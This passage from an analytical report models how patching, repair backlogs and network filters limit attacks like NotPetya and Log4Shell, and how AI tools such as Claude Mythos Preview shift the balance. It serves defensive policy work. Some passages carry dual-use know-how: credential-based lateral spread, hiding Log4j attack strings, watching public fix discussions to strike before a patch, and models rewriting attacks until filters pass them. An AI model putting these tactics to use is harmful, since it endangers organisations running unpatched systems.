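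NotPetya looked like ransomware, but the security company ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots cunning backdoor* (2017) concludes that the attackers meant to cause damage and made recovery of the files very unlikely. ESET (2017) also described the attack as the latest in a series in Ukraine carried out through trusted software suppliers. The US government later attributed it to the Russian military.

The supplier this time was the maker of M.E.Doc, which about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used for their accounts. Cisco Talos, a research team at the network equipment maker Cisco, investigated at the company and reported its findings in *The MeDoc Connection*. Attackers had put a backdoor in three M.E.Doc updates, the first on 14 April. A computer with the backdoor contacted M.E.Doc's update server every two minutes and carried out any commands it received. On 27 June the attackers used an administrator's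 stolen password to redirect that traffic to their own server. New organisations became infected from 09:12 to 12:31 UTC, and Cisco Talos found that every initial installation of the malware had come through M.E.Doc.

Microsoft's patch made no difference at this stage, because the customers' own accounting software ran the malware. Installing updates promptly, which would have protected a computer from WannaCry, could deliver the backdoor sooner.

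CISA's *Petya Ransomware* (2017) explains that NotPetya spread within a network using EternalBlue and a related exploit, both of which the March patch blocked. The malware also stole Windows passwords and other credentials from the infected computer, then used them with two legitimate administration tools to run itself on other computers. CISA found that stolen credentials were the most effective method in most cases. This method also worked on patched computers, because the malware appeared to be an administrator with permission to install software.

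NotPetya left the Danish shipping company Maersk little time to respond. Its Ukrainian office had M.E.Doc on one server, and an administrator had logged in to that server the day before the attack. NotPetya obtained the administrator's credentials and spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes. Within about an hour it had disabled the company's computer systems worldwide. Seventeen port terminals had trouble with cranes or gates, and Maersk had to replace 49,000 computers. A former executive put the total cost at $350 million, of which only $30 million was for recovery.

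Suppose that C₁ is the share of machines with the patch and C₂ is the share on which stolen credentials don't work. If the two are independent, the share that NotPetya can infect from inside the network is

1 − C₁ · C₂

With a half-life of 100 days, C₁ is about 52% on day 105. If stolen credentials work on half of the machines, so that C₂ is 50%, NotPetya can infect 74% of them. Raising patch coverage to 95% lowers this only to 53%, and even perfect patching leaves 50%. The two defences blocked different routes, so an attacker could get in wherever either was missing, rather than having to defeat both. Measuring only patch coverage would therefore have made the network seem much safer than it was.

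Limiting what each administrator account could reach would have raised C₂. Separating the Ukrainian office's network from the rest of the company would have helped even if both defences failed there. After the attack, Cisco Talos recommended separating networks in this way and giving systems in Ukraine only the access they needed.

Better monitoring might also have helped, but probably less than the Idaho National Laboratory report suggests. The report identifies 102 signs of the attack before the main disruption, and rates 22 of them as relatively likely to have been noticeable in the preceding five days. It assumes that NotPetya arrived with the update of 22 June and lay dormant. Cisco Talos' evidence suggests that the update contained only the backdoor and that the destructive program arrived on 27 June. If so, many of the signs would have appeared only minutes before the damage.

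### Log4Shell and the copies nobody could find

In 2021 the difficulty was finding the software that needed a fix. Log4j is a free component that records events in programs written in Java, and developers had built it into thousands of products. A feature added in 2013 let Log4j fetch data from other computers. An attacker who got a specially written line of text into a log, for example by typing it into a form, could make the program download and run hostile code. This flaw became known as Log4Shell.

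The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) gives the official chronology. The US government set up the Board, with members from government and industry, to investigate major cyber incidents.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2021 | An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reports the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j |
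| 29 November | Log4j's developers begin reviewing code for a fix in public |
| 1 December | Earliest known exploitation begins |
| 5 December | The fix enters the public source code |
| 9 December | A Chinese security company posts about the flaw, and reports of attacks appear |
| 10 December | Apache releases the fixed version |
| 14–28 December | Researchers disclose three more flaws in Log4j 2, each of which needs a newer version |

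The activity on 1 December lasted two days, and the company that saw it thought somebody was testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration code. The Cyber Safety Review Board looked at classified and public information and found no other confirmed exploitation before 9 December. The fix may have revealed the flaw. The Chinese company's post analysed a test version that Apache had published on 6 December, so the Board thought it reasonable to suppose that the company, or someone connected to it, had found the flaw there, but could not confirm this.

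Lohn and Jackson say defenders had a head start in this case, because Apache had a patch ready when it announced the flaw on 9 December. In the Board's less favourable account, another party disclosed the flaw first and Apache then brought its release forward. Still, the private report had given the developers two weeks to work on the fix. Without that report, users might have waited much longer than a day for the patch.

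Attackers and researchers began searching for vulnerable systems almost immediately. One company saw a spike in scanning within two hours of publication, and after five days the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted exploits a second. These counts exaggerate the number of attacks, since Akamai, a similar company, traced only about 57% of the exploitation activity it saw in the first week to known malicious actors.

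Owners first had to find out whether they had Log4j. Apache had no customer list, and common scanning tools could miss a copy inside another product. Owners of such a product often had to wait for its supplier to issue an upgrade. A *software bill of materials*, which lists a program's components, should help owners find Log4j. The Board spoke to groups representing organisations that used these lists, but none reported using them to find vulnerable copies. The lists often lacked version numbers or described components inconsistently.

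An owner who upgraded on the first day needed up to three more upgrades before the end of the month because of the later flaws, so a system that counted as protected could need work again a day later. In the meantime, some owners deleted the vulnerable file, filtered network traffic or disconnected machines.

Legal pressure may have sped up some of the work. CISA gave civilian federal agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw, and the Federal Trade Commission warned that it would pursue companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data. According to anecdotal reports, the warning led many organisations to act. NHS Digital had no comparable power over trusts in 2017.

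The start delay for Log4Shell was therefore short, but the half-life for buried copies was long and the coverage ceiling was uncertain. In July 2022 the Board found that many organisations had still not fully patched, and it expected vulnerable copies to remain for "perhaps a decade or longer". It gave no percentage, and any figure would have been hard to interpret because nobody had a complete list of the systems that contained Log4j.

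Yet the harm seems to have been smaller than many experts expected. The Board knew of no significant Log4j attack on critical infrastructure, despite ransomware cases and activity by state-backed hackers. Its evidence was limited, because many organisations did not record how attackers had got in and most reporting was voluntary. The response still took a lot of time. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on it, about a year's work for 16 people. The effort also delayed other work across organisations, including responses to other vulnerabilities.

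### Comparison with a 100-day half-life

With a constant half-life of 100 days, 66% of systems would have been unpatched when WannaCry spread and 48% when NotPetya did. The only direct check comes from the NHS. By the evening of 14 May 2017, day 61, 44% of GP practices had applied the necessary patches and 56% had not, compared with 65.5% unpatched in the model.

This is weak support for the model. The 44% is a share of practices, not computers, and includes a weekend of emergency work, so coverage when the attack began was probably lower. GP practices also relied on outside IT suppliers, so their figure may be a poor guide to coverage in hospitals. For NotPetya, neither CISA nor Cisco Talos reports what share of machines had the patch on 27 June. WannaCry may have pushed coverage above the model's 52%, as earlier outbreaks had done with other patches, but the damage from NotPetya can't show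 whether it did, because the malware also infected patched machines.

| Attack or date | Days since the fix | Unpatched with a 100-day half-life | Evidence from the time |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| WannaCry | 59 | 66% | 56% of GP practices still unpatched two days later |
| NotPetya | 105 | 48% | No share from CISA or Cisco Talos |
| Log4Shell, public disclosure | −1 | 100% | No fixed version released |
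| Log4Shell, Board's report | 213 | 23% | "Many" organisations not fully patched |

The constant half-life fits the long tail of Log4Shell much less well. Hundreds of millions of devices may have had the flaw. If half of those still vulnerable were fixed every 100 days, fewer than one would be left after about eight years. The Board's forecast of a decade or longer implies that some copies will take far longer to disappear, which is consistent with the slowdown seen in other patching data. Lohn and Jackson noted that the internet was still "littered with vulnerable systems" four months after disclosure.

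The NHS figures also show that unpatched systems don't always get infected. WannaCry infected about 7.5% of England's roughly 7,900 GP practices. At least 56% were probably unpatched at the time, so no more than about 13% of the unpatched practices were infected. Firewalls and the researcher's quick action probably account for much of the gap between the number unpatched and the number infected. A model that counted every unpatched practice as infected would have overestimated infections by a factor of at least seven.

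### What an AI-equipped attacker might have changed

None of the official accounts mentions AI, so its possible effect on these attacks is a matter of inference.

With a model like Claude Mythos Preview, WannaCry's makers might not have needed the leaked exploit. The model can build exploits from some Windows patches, but the flaws in Anthropic's tests required existing access to the machine. EternalBlue worked across a network, so the model might have failed here. If an AI-built worm had appeared three days after the patch, and the share of unpatched systems halved every 100 days, 98% of systems would have been unpatched instead of 66%. Each infected machine would have infected about 1.5 times as many others at first. The NHS would have received its first alert the same day the worm appeared.

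If the attackers had also used a model to review their code, they could well have learned that anyone could stop the attack by registering one web address. Without that weakness, WannaCry would probably have kept spreading through the weekend, and many more GP practices could have found their computers locked on Monday. A careful human programmer could have noticed the problem too, so AI would have helped here only by making competent review available to careless attackers.

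AI would probably have changed NotPetya less. Its makers already controlled a trusted update server, and the malware spread through Maersk in only seven minutes. An AI agent might have found other routes in networks where stolen credentials didn't work, though that was still difficult for the AI agents in the PaperCut campaign of 2026.

The more important change could be in who can attempt such an operation. Cisco Talos judged that the attackers had given up a valuable capability by using their access to M.E.Doc for one destructive attack, and that they probably had or could easily get similar access elsewhere. If AI makes software suppliers easier to break into, more groups may be willing to give up their access for a single attack.

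AI could have saved attackers little time in writing the basic Log4Shell exploit, which one security institute called "unbelievably simple". But it might have helped them find the flaw earlier. Log4j's developers began discussing the fix in public on 29 November, ten days before the flaw became widely known. An attacker using AI to watch changes to popular open-source projects could have noticed the discussion and attacked before any fixed version existed.

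AI could also have helped attackers after the first weeks. Log4j was part of thousands of products, and an attacker had to find a way to get the hostile text into each product's logs. This work may be one reason exploitation was lower than experts feared, although the Cyber Safety Review Board doesn't offer that explanation. An AI agent could have tried many products with little effort, including obscure ones that human attackers had ignored. Defenders could have used a similar agent to search their own systems for buried copies of Log4j, which might have saved the federal department many of its 33,000 hours. But if a copy was inside a supplier's product, they might still have had to wait for the supplier's upgrade.

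## The surge of discovered flaws before software is hardened

WannaCry and Log4Shell each depended on a single flaw. An AI model that searches many programs at once can, within a few months, give developers thousands of flaws to fix. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that this will eventually favour defenders, whom they expect to use language models more efficiently than attackers do and to fix flaws before new code is released. But they warn that the transition "may be tumultuous".

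Their precedent is the *fuzzer*, a program that feeds another program many random inputs and watches for crashes. When people first used fuzzers on a large scale, some worried that attackers would find flaws faster. Attackers did, but fuzzers are now an essential defensive tool. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because a person still has to turn a fuzzer's crash into an exploit, while Claude Mythos Preview can both find flaws and write exploits for them. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it in the evening to find a way to take over a program remotely and had a working exploit the next morning.

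To win in the long run, defenders have to find and remove old flaws faster than developers add new ones, and they need enough people to make the repairs. It also helps if new code is cleaner than old code. At the launch of Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that AI would help produce "new software with far fewer security bugs".

### A backlog of 1,000 flaws

Suppose a collection of programs contains 1,000 flaws that nobody has found, and developers add 5 more each week in new code. With older tools, defenders find 0.5% of the hidden flaws each week, or 5 flaws, so the number of hidden flaws stays at 1,000. Defenders can repair 10 a week, so they fix each flaw soon after finding it.

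A better tool then raises the discovery rate to 5% a week. At first it finds about 50 flaws a week, five times as many as defenders can repair. The number of finds falls as the hidden stock shrinks towards 100, where 5% of the stock equals the 5 new flaws added each week. After t weeks, the number still hidden is

100 + 900 · e^(−0.05t)

If defenders make k repairs a week, the backlog of flaws that they know about but haven't fixed is

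900 · (1 − e^(−0.05t)) − (k − 5) · t

until it reaches zero. Five of each week's repairs only offset the new flaws, so k − 5 is the number left for reducing the old stock.

With 10 repairs a week, the backlog peaks near 580 after 44 weeks and clears after about 180. With 20 repairs a week, it peaks near 270 after 22 weeks and clears after about 56. Doubling the repair rate has such a large effect because it triples the repairs left for old flaws, from 5 a week to 15.

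| Week | Still hidden | Known but unfixed, 10 repairs a week | Known but unfixed, 20 repairs a week | All unfixed flaws, 10 repairs | All unfixed flaws, 20 repairs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 17 | 485 | 430 | 260 | 915 | 745 |
| 44 | 200 | 580 | 140 | 780 | 340 |
| 56 | 155 | 565 | 5 | 720 | 160 |
| 104 | 105 | 375 | 0 | 480 | 105 |
| 180 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

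The total number of unfixed flaws falls throughout. What rises is the number that somebody already knows about or could easily find.

Suppose attackers get the same tool after 17 weeks, about the 120-day lag in the earlier worked example. With 10 repairs a week, 915 flaws remain, and attackers find 5% of them, or about 46, in their first week. With 20 repairs a week, 745 remain and attackers find about 37. Both figures are far more than the 5 a week they could have found with the older tool, so doubling the repairs has helped only a little by then. If attackers get the tool after a year instead, 740 flaws remain with 10 repairs a week and 220 with 20, so the extra repairs make a much bigger difference.

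The backlog also delays repairs past disclosure deadlines. By convention, finders publish a flaw 90 days after discovery, even if no patch exists. If defenders fix 10 flaws a week in the order they were found, a flaw found at the peak waits 58 weeks. At 20 a week, the longest wait is 13.5 weeks, or about 95 days, which narrowly misses the deadline.

Fixing the most serious flaws first would help a great deal. Suppose 27% of the flaws are serious, roughly the share Mythos Preview estimated in open-source software. If defenders repair those first, even 10 repairs a week keep the backlog of serious flaws to about 11 and clear it after about 14 weeks. This assumes defenders can tell at once which flaws are serious. But Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both reported that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious exploit, so some postponed flaws would be more dangerous than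 they looked.

The rate at which new code adds flaws matters as much as the rate of repair. If developers use AI to catch four-fifths of new flaws before release, only 1 a week gets through. With 10 repairs a week, the backlog clears after about 108 weeks instead of 180, and the number of undiscovered flaws eventually settles at 20 instead of 100. But if developers use AI mainly to write more code and add 10 flaws a week, the total stays at 1,000 indefinitely, and defenders eventually have a permanent backlog of 800 known flaws.

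In this example, a repair means a released patch. Users still have to install it, and attackers can study it in the meantime, so the danger continues after the backlog is cleared.

### Can the stock of flaws run out?

The example assumes that a fixed share of the hidden flaws turns up each week, so defenders would eventually find almost all of them if nobody added new ones. Real searches may slow down much more. Lohn and Jackson describe the number of flaws found per week with a *power law*,

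C · t^(−α)

where C is roughly the initial weekly rate and α measures how much harder each new flaw is to find than the last. The total found from week 1 onwards is finite if α exceeds 1, and equals C / (α − 1). If α is 1 or less, the total grows without limit.

Simple fuzzers have an α between 2 and 4. Lohn and Jackson assume an α of 3 for their example fuzzer, and a C of 85.5 then fits its results. It would find about 43 flaws in total however long it ran, most of them within 18 days. Participants in a *bug bounty* programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, have a combined α of only about 0.4. With a C of 6, they would find 97 flaws in the first year after the initial rush and about 416 over ten years, and would keep finding more indefinitely.

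Lohn and Jackson acknowledge that no program contains infinitely many flaws, so the second curve must eventually fail. The first curve is limited because a fuzzer that no longer finds anything has reached the limit of its own method, and the software may still contain other kinds of flaws. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program that is one of the most heavily fuzzed in the world. The flaw depends on a single video frame being divided into 65,536 pieces, when ordinary frames have only a handful. Mythos Preview also found several other important flaws in FFmpeg after several hundred runs that cost about $10,000 in total.

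AI could make a search faster, which raises C, or more inventive, which lowers α. Lohn and Jackson compare a system ten times as fast as the bug-bounty hunters with one whose α is ten times smaller. They emphasise that the inventive system eventually overtakes the fast one, but their numbers imply that the fast system finds more flaws per week for the first eleven and a half years and stays ahead in total flaws found for about 41 years. They conclude that speed is better for testing software before its release, when the aim is to leave little for attackers. Inventiveness after release could be counterproductive, because it keeps uncovering new flaws for defenders to manage.

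The search for flaws can go on forever without creating an endless backlog of repairs. At the bug-bounty hunters' rate, finds fall from 6 a week at the start to 1.2 after one year and 0.5 after ten, so a team that can repair one flaw a week would eventually keep up. But attackers could also keep finding new flaws, so the software would never become completely safe.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove a related result about attacks on AI systems, such as hidden instructions in a document that an AI assistant reads. Suppose there are N possible attacks, and testers find each unresolved one with a probability of at least ε in every round. If each repair works, and later changes do not undo it, defenders will eventually block all N attacks with probability 1. The chance that any attack remains after t rounds is at most

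N · (1 − ε)^t

If there are 1,000 possible attacks and defenders have a 5% chance of blocking each one per round, they can be 95% sure of having blocked them all after about 200 rounds. If the set of possible attacks keeps growing, defenders may eventually block each particular attack and still have at least one gap at every moment.

The result applies to ordinary software only by analogy, in which new releases, which add flaws, would take the place of the growing set of attacks. The proof also assumes that defenders repair everything they find before the next round, so there is no backlog. The result therefore supports the long-run claim only for software that changes slowly and has enough people to repair it.

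### When attackers multiply faster than defenders repair

Cosandal and colleagues count the exploits that each flaw attracts while its population of attackers grows, which is a better measure of harm than the number of flaws counted in the backlog example. For a flaw of age t, the expected number of attackers is proportional to e^(κt) − 1, where κ is the attackers' net growth rate. Defenders discover the flaw at rate δ. It then joins a queue, where they patch μ flaws per unit of time while γ new ones arrive.

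The time from joining the queue to being patched depends on the spare capacity, μ − γ. A team that can patch 1.0 flaws per unit of time and receives 0.8 has a spare capacity of only 0.2. The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if κ is below both δ and the spare capacity, and it then equals

(θλ₀ / κ) · [(g − 1) / κ − 1 / (μ − γ) − 1 / δ]

where g = δ(μ − γ) / [(δ − κ)(μ − γ − κ)], θ is the rate at which each attacker carries out an exploit and leaves, and λ₀ is the rate at which attackers arrive independently of the others.

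The baseline of 34 exploits per flaw in the numerical example follows from θ = 0.25, λ₀ = 0.4, κ = 0.15, δ = 0.25 and μ − γ = 0.2. These values give g = 10, so the bracket is 60 − 5 − 4 = 51. Multiplying it by θλ₀/κ = 2/3 gives 34.

When AI doubles the capabilities of both sides, the patching rate rises from 1.0 to 2.0 while flaws still arrive at 0.8, so spare patching capacity grows sixfold, from 0.2 to 1.2. The discovery rate only doubles, to 0.50. This is slightly below the attackers' new growth rate of 0.55, so the expected number of exploits becomes unbounded.

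Most flaws attract fewer exploits after both sides improve, even though the average rises. With the published parameters, a flaw with the median lifetime attracts about 4.3 exploits in the baseline and 0.8 after the improvements, because defenders fix it in less than a third of the time. Only the longest-lived flaws, about one in 1,000, attract more exploits than their counterparts in the baseline. If something limited each flaw to about 2,400 exploits, such as a shortage of attackers, the average would be lower after the doubling than before it.

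The result is also sensitive to small changes. If the defenders' capabilities increased by a factor of 2.5 while the attackers' doubled, the average would be about 7 exploits per flaw, compared with 34 in the baseline. Increasing the baseline arrival rate of new flaws by 5%, from 0.8 to 0.84, raises the average to about 167, and at 0.85 it becomes unbounded. A team with little spare capacity may therefore cope well until new code becomes slightly worse.

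Yun and colleagues reach a milder conclusion with an earlier queue model. When AI speeds up flaw arrivals, attacks and repairs fourfold, the average backlog stays the same and attackers still exploit about 41% of flaws. Exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time because four times as many flaws arrive. If only the attackers' side speeds up, attackers exploit about two-thirds of the flaws.

In their model, spare repair capacity also reduces exploitation. When defenders devote just enough effort to match 100 new flaws per unit of time, attackers exploit 6.79 of them. Doubling that effort reduces the number to 0.29. When Yun and colleagues fitted the model to their records of open-source flaws, they estimated that repair capacity was about nine times as high in some periods as in others.

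Neither calculation includes the surge. Cosandal and colleagues' model assumes a steady state, in which flaws join the patch queue at the same rate that developers create them, however fast the search is. The backlog example covers the earlier period, when a new tool reveals many years of accumulated flaws at once. Defenders with plenty of patching capacity in the long run can still be overwhelmed for a year or more.

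### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

The best public evidence of a surge comes from Project Glasswing. Anthropic says that by 22 May 2026 it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in widely used software. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the number of reports and patches for flaws of every severity in those projects.

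| Stage, open-source projects | Serious flaws | All flaws |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mythos Preview's estimate | 6,202 | 23,019 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 | – |
| Of those, genuine | 1,587 | – |
| Of those, confirmed as serious | 1,094 | – |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 |
| Public advisory issued | 65 | 88 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, but only 6% of all reported flaws. If the 97 patches for all flaws include the 75 for serious ones, maintainers had patched only about 2% of the rest. That is consistent with their working on the most dangerous flaws first.

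Much of the backlog had not yet reached the maintainers. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws, and nobody had checked about 4,450 of the model's other candidates. Based on the confirmation rate so far, Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 candidates to be genuine and serious, or about 52 for each flaw already patched.

Carlini and colleagues had earlier been more optimistic about the model's severity ratings. Experts gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of the first 198 reports they reviewed. In the larger sample, they confirmed only 62% of the candidates as serious, although 91% were genuine flaws. The 89% and 62% figures measure slightly different things, but the larger sample suggests that people still have to check severity before deciding what to fix first.

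Anthropic gives three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the usual 90-day period, Anthropic may have missed patches that maintainers released without an advisory, and maintainers were already overloaded. Maintainers had been receiving many poor reports written with AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Anthropic says serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. If every fix took two weeks and Anthropic had reported flaws at a steady rate since the launch on 7 April, maintainers would have patched about 69% of the reported flaws by 22 May. The actual share was 14%, so either most reports were very recent or the average covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed. In the second case, two weeks would be a poor guide to how long the remaining fixes will take.

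Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, an average of fewer than six each. Even that number may be hard to manage, because a volunteer may need days to understand and fix a single flaw, and some projects will have received many more than six. For 1,129 flaws, Anthropic skipped its own checks at the maintainers' request, so the maintainers got the reports sooner but had to work out which flaws were genuine.

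Organisations that fix their own code seem to be much faster, since they don't have to persuade a volunteer to make the change. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That figure comes from Anthropic, which sells the tool, and does not show how serious the flaws were.

Money can add repair capacity, but Anthropic initially committed much more to running its model. In April it offered up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Credits can also pay for writing fixes, so the two amounts don't neatly divide into search and repair. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. In the backlog example, money that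 doubled the repairs would save more than two years. How much repair capacity this fund could add depends on whether maintainers can find enough people who understand their code.

### More patches from large vendors

Large vendors have had more success turning discoveries into patches. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times the usual number of patches into one release. Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic collected these examples from its partners, so the sample probably overrepresents successes.

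Microsoft said that its number of new patches would keep growing for some time, but its monthly totals up to May don't show a clear surge. *Patch Tuesday March 2026* (Bicer, 2026) counts 78 fixes in March and 55 in February, compared with an average of 93 over the previous year. *Patch Tuesday May 2026* (Bicer, 2026) counts 118, which is above that average but well below the 172 flaws in Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday* (2025) for the previous October. Bicer and Rapid7 may count differently, however. Microsoft's totals also vary enough from month to month that one high figure is weak evidence of an effect from AI.

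A wider count gives clearer evidence of a surge. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counts the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded publicly. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. These totals will probably rise, because some flaws enter public records long after they are discovered.

More published flaws can mean more danger or more repair. When a vendor finds and patches a flaw, attackers have one fewer zero-day, but they can study the patch and exploit the flaw as an n-day against customers who are slow to install it. The increase is good for users whose software updates quickly, but less clearly good for hospitals that take more than a year to install a patch.

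### Did Mythos Preview cause the surge?

Some critics doubt that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws than earlier models. The strongest example is curl, a program and code library for transferring data. Experts had audited curl more thoroughly than most software, and its maintainers had already used several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and reported four others that turned out to be false. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found flaws better than the earlier tools.

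Aisle, a security startup, used smaller public models to identify many of the flaws Anthropic had described. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) cites this as a reason to doubt how large the advance was. Recognising a flaw someone has already found can be much easier than searching a whole program for one, so Aisle's test doesn't show that the smaller models would have made the same discoveries. If they could have, attackers had access to similar tools before Anthropic's announcement, and defenders never had a head start in finding flaws.

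Spending could also explain the surge in recorded flaws. Epoch AI points out that Project Glasswing paid for an unusually large search, and that older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In Anthropic's own tests, Carlini and colleagues gave several models one attempt at each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. Claude Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 of the less severe crashes. Mythos Preview caused 595, a little more than twice as many with the same number of attempts, although its attempts may have cost more. An improvement of that size would account for only part of a tenfold increase in discoveries.

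The doubters have a good case about discovering flaws, but their case about writing exploits is weak. Carlini and colleagues repeatedly asked Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to exploit flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Across about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them about exploits, Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). Better discovery adds flaws to the backlog, and better exploit writing makes each of them more dangerous.

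Mythos Preview may also have helped defenders by making few false reports. Cloudflare considered its false positive rate better than that of human testers, and curl's maintainers also noted how few of its reports were false. Epoch AI thinks this may be one of its main practical advantages, because people spend less time checking each report. When checking reports is the bottleneck, a model that finds the same flaws with fewer mistakes can speed up repairs.

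### Will defenders win in the long run?

Curl, the doubters' best example, is also good evidence for Anthropic's long-run claim. Repeated audits and AI searches seem to have removed most of the flaws that such tools can find, and a stronger model then found almost nothing. If other projects could reach that state, the surge would end. But FFmpeg had also been tested exhaustively by the methods of its time, and a new method found more flaws. Curl may have another surge when a new model searches in a different way.

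Blank (2026) argues in *Anthropic Mythos* that the model has tilted the odds towards attackers, and contrasts it with the danger security experts had long expected from quantum computers. A powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the internet's encryption, but experts treated that as a single shock, and the US has already published standards for replacement encryption. AI models keep improving, so defenders may face a series of shocks that no single replacement would end.

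Suppose that, in the backlog example, better models make another 200 old flaws findable each year, or nearly 4 a week, in addition to the 5 from new code. With 10 repairs a week, the backlog shrinks by only about one flaw a week and takes nearly 14 years to clear instead of three and a half. With 20 repairs a week, it takes about 72 weeks, 16 more than in the original example. Steady improvement in AI therefore doesn't rule out Anthropic's new equilibrium, but it makes repair capacity far more important.

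The evidence from 2026 supports some parts of the forecast better than others. Mozilla's record shows that a well-staffed developer can fix hundreds of flaws quickly, while the open-source figures show many small projects falling behind, at least in the first months. There is much less evidence that AI-written code will have fewer flaws. Developers can scan code before release, when attackers usually can't see it, which gives defence a lasting advantage. But they could also use the time AI saves to release more code with less care. The backlog depends on how many new flaws reach users each week, so fewer flaws per thousand lines would then not be enough to reduce it.

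## Defences at chokepoints and defences on every machine

A *chokepoint defence* is run by a few operators through whom most traffic, updates or orders pass, while an *endpoint defence* has to be installed by each owner on each machine or site. For example, a company that carries traffic for millions of websites can add a rule that blocks an attack on all of them, but a patch for the same flaw protects each site only after its owner installs it.

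Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for roughly a fifth of the web by its own account, is such an operator. According to Cloudflare's *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026), a new rule reaches the company's entire network in under 30 seconds. Writing the rule takes longer. Cloudflare traditionally aimed to have a working rule within 12 hours of the first demonstration of an exploit, but it no longer considers that fast enough.

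### Adding a filter to the timing model

Suppose that a share q of attacks has to pass a filter, and that the filter stops a share e of those. The share of attacks that get past it, or never meet it, is 1 − q·e. They succeed only against unpatched systems, so the exposed share is

(1 − q·e) · (1 − C)

In the worked example, 43.5% of systems are unpatched when attackers get the capability on day 120. With q = 0.6 and e = 0.8, the filter stops 48% of attacks, and exposure falls to about 23%. Patching alone would take another 94 days to reach that level. In general, a filter gives the same reduction as h · log2(1/(1 − q·e)) days of patching, so it saves the most time where owners patch slowly.

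| Filter | Exposure on day 120 | Equivalent extra patching |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 43.5% | – |
| q = 0.2, e = 0.8 | 37% | 25 days |
| q = 0.6, e = 0.8 | 23% | 94 days |
| q = 0.6, e = 1 | 17% | 132 days |
| q = 0.8, e = 0.8 | 16% | 147 days |

The second row shows roughly what a single operator with a fifth of the traffic could achieve. In the main example, extending the filter to another fifth of attacks helps slightly more than making the filter perfect.

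The formula assumes that filter and patch fail independently, but an owner who neglects patches may also have never signed up for a filtering service. If 30% of attacks on unpatched systems are routed through the filter, exposure is 33% instead of 23%. If 90% are, because neglected sites tend to sit on large hosting platforms, exposure is 12%. The relevant q is therefore the share for unpatched systems, which is harder to measure than an operator's share of all traffic.

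An attacker can also try again. If a filter stops 80% of attempts, someone with ten truly different versions of the exploit has an 89% chance of getting at least one through. Most versions are not that different. Cloudflare notes that an AI model can produce thousands of variations with the same underlying pattern, and that one rule will catch them all. The larger danger is a model that learns what the filter blocks and rewrites the attack until it passes. Against a patient attacker, e can be much lower than the share of blocked requests in an operator's logs.

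### Emergency filters in 2021 and 2025

During Log4Shell, attacks began before filters were in place. Graham-Cumming and Martinho, in *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure*, date the disclosure to 14:25 UTC on 9 December 2021 and report that Cloudflare saw the first attempted attack after that nine minutes later. Shah and Calderon (2021), in *How Cloudflare security responded to Log4j 2 vulnerability*, report that Cloudflare's first rule went live at 09:56 the next morning. Sites behind Cloudflare therefore went about 19.5 hours without a specific rule, but most owners needed far longer than that to find their copies of Log4j.

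The earliest attacks contained a recognisable string of text, which a simple rule could block. After a couple of days, many attackers were hiding the string with Log4j's own features, such as one that converts text to lower case, so that it appeared only once Log4j processed the message. Graham-Cumming and Martinho also warned that logged data doesn't always come from the internet. A filter on internet traffic can't block text that reaches Log4j from inside a company.

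The filter did save some repeated work. When researchers disclosed a second Log4j flaw, owners who had already upgraded had to upgrade again, but the filter's existing rules gave the same protection against the new flaw, according to Cloudflare's *Protection against CVE-2021-45046, the additional Log4j RCE vulnerability* (2021).

Four years later, the operators were warned about a flaw before it became public. React is a widely used library for building websites, and in November 2025 the researcher Lachlan Davidson found that a single web request could make many React servers run an attacker's code. He reported the flaw, now called React2Shell, on 29 November, and the React team published it with a patch on 3 December. Between those dates, Vercel, a hosting company that maintains a popular framework built on React, warned Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare and other operators. Cloudflare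 switched on its firewall rule for both paying and free customers at 17:00 GMT on 2 December (Cloudflare, 2025). The rule's description named React only after the disclosure (Cloudflare, *WAF Release*, 2025).

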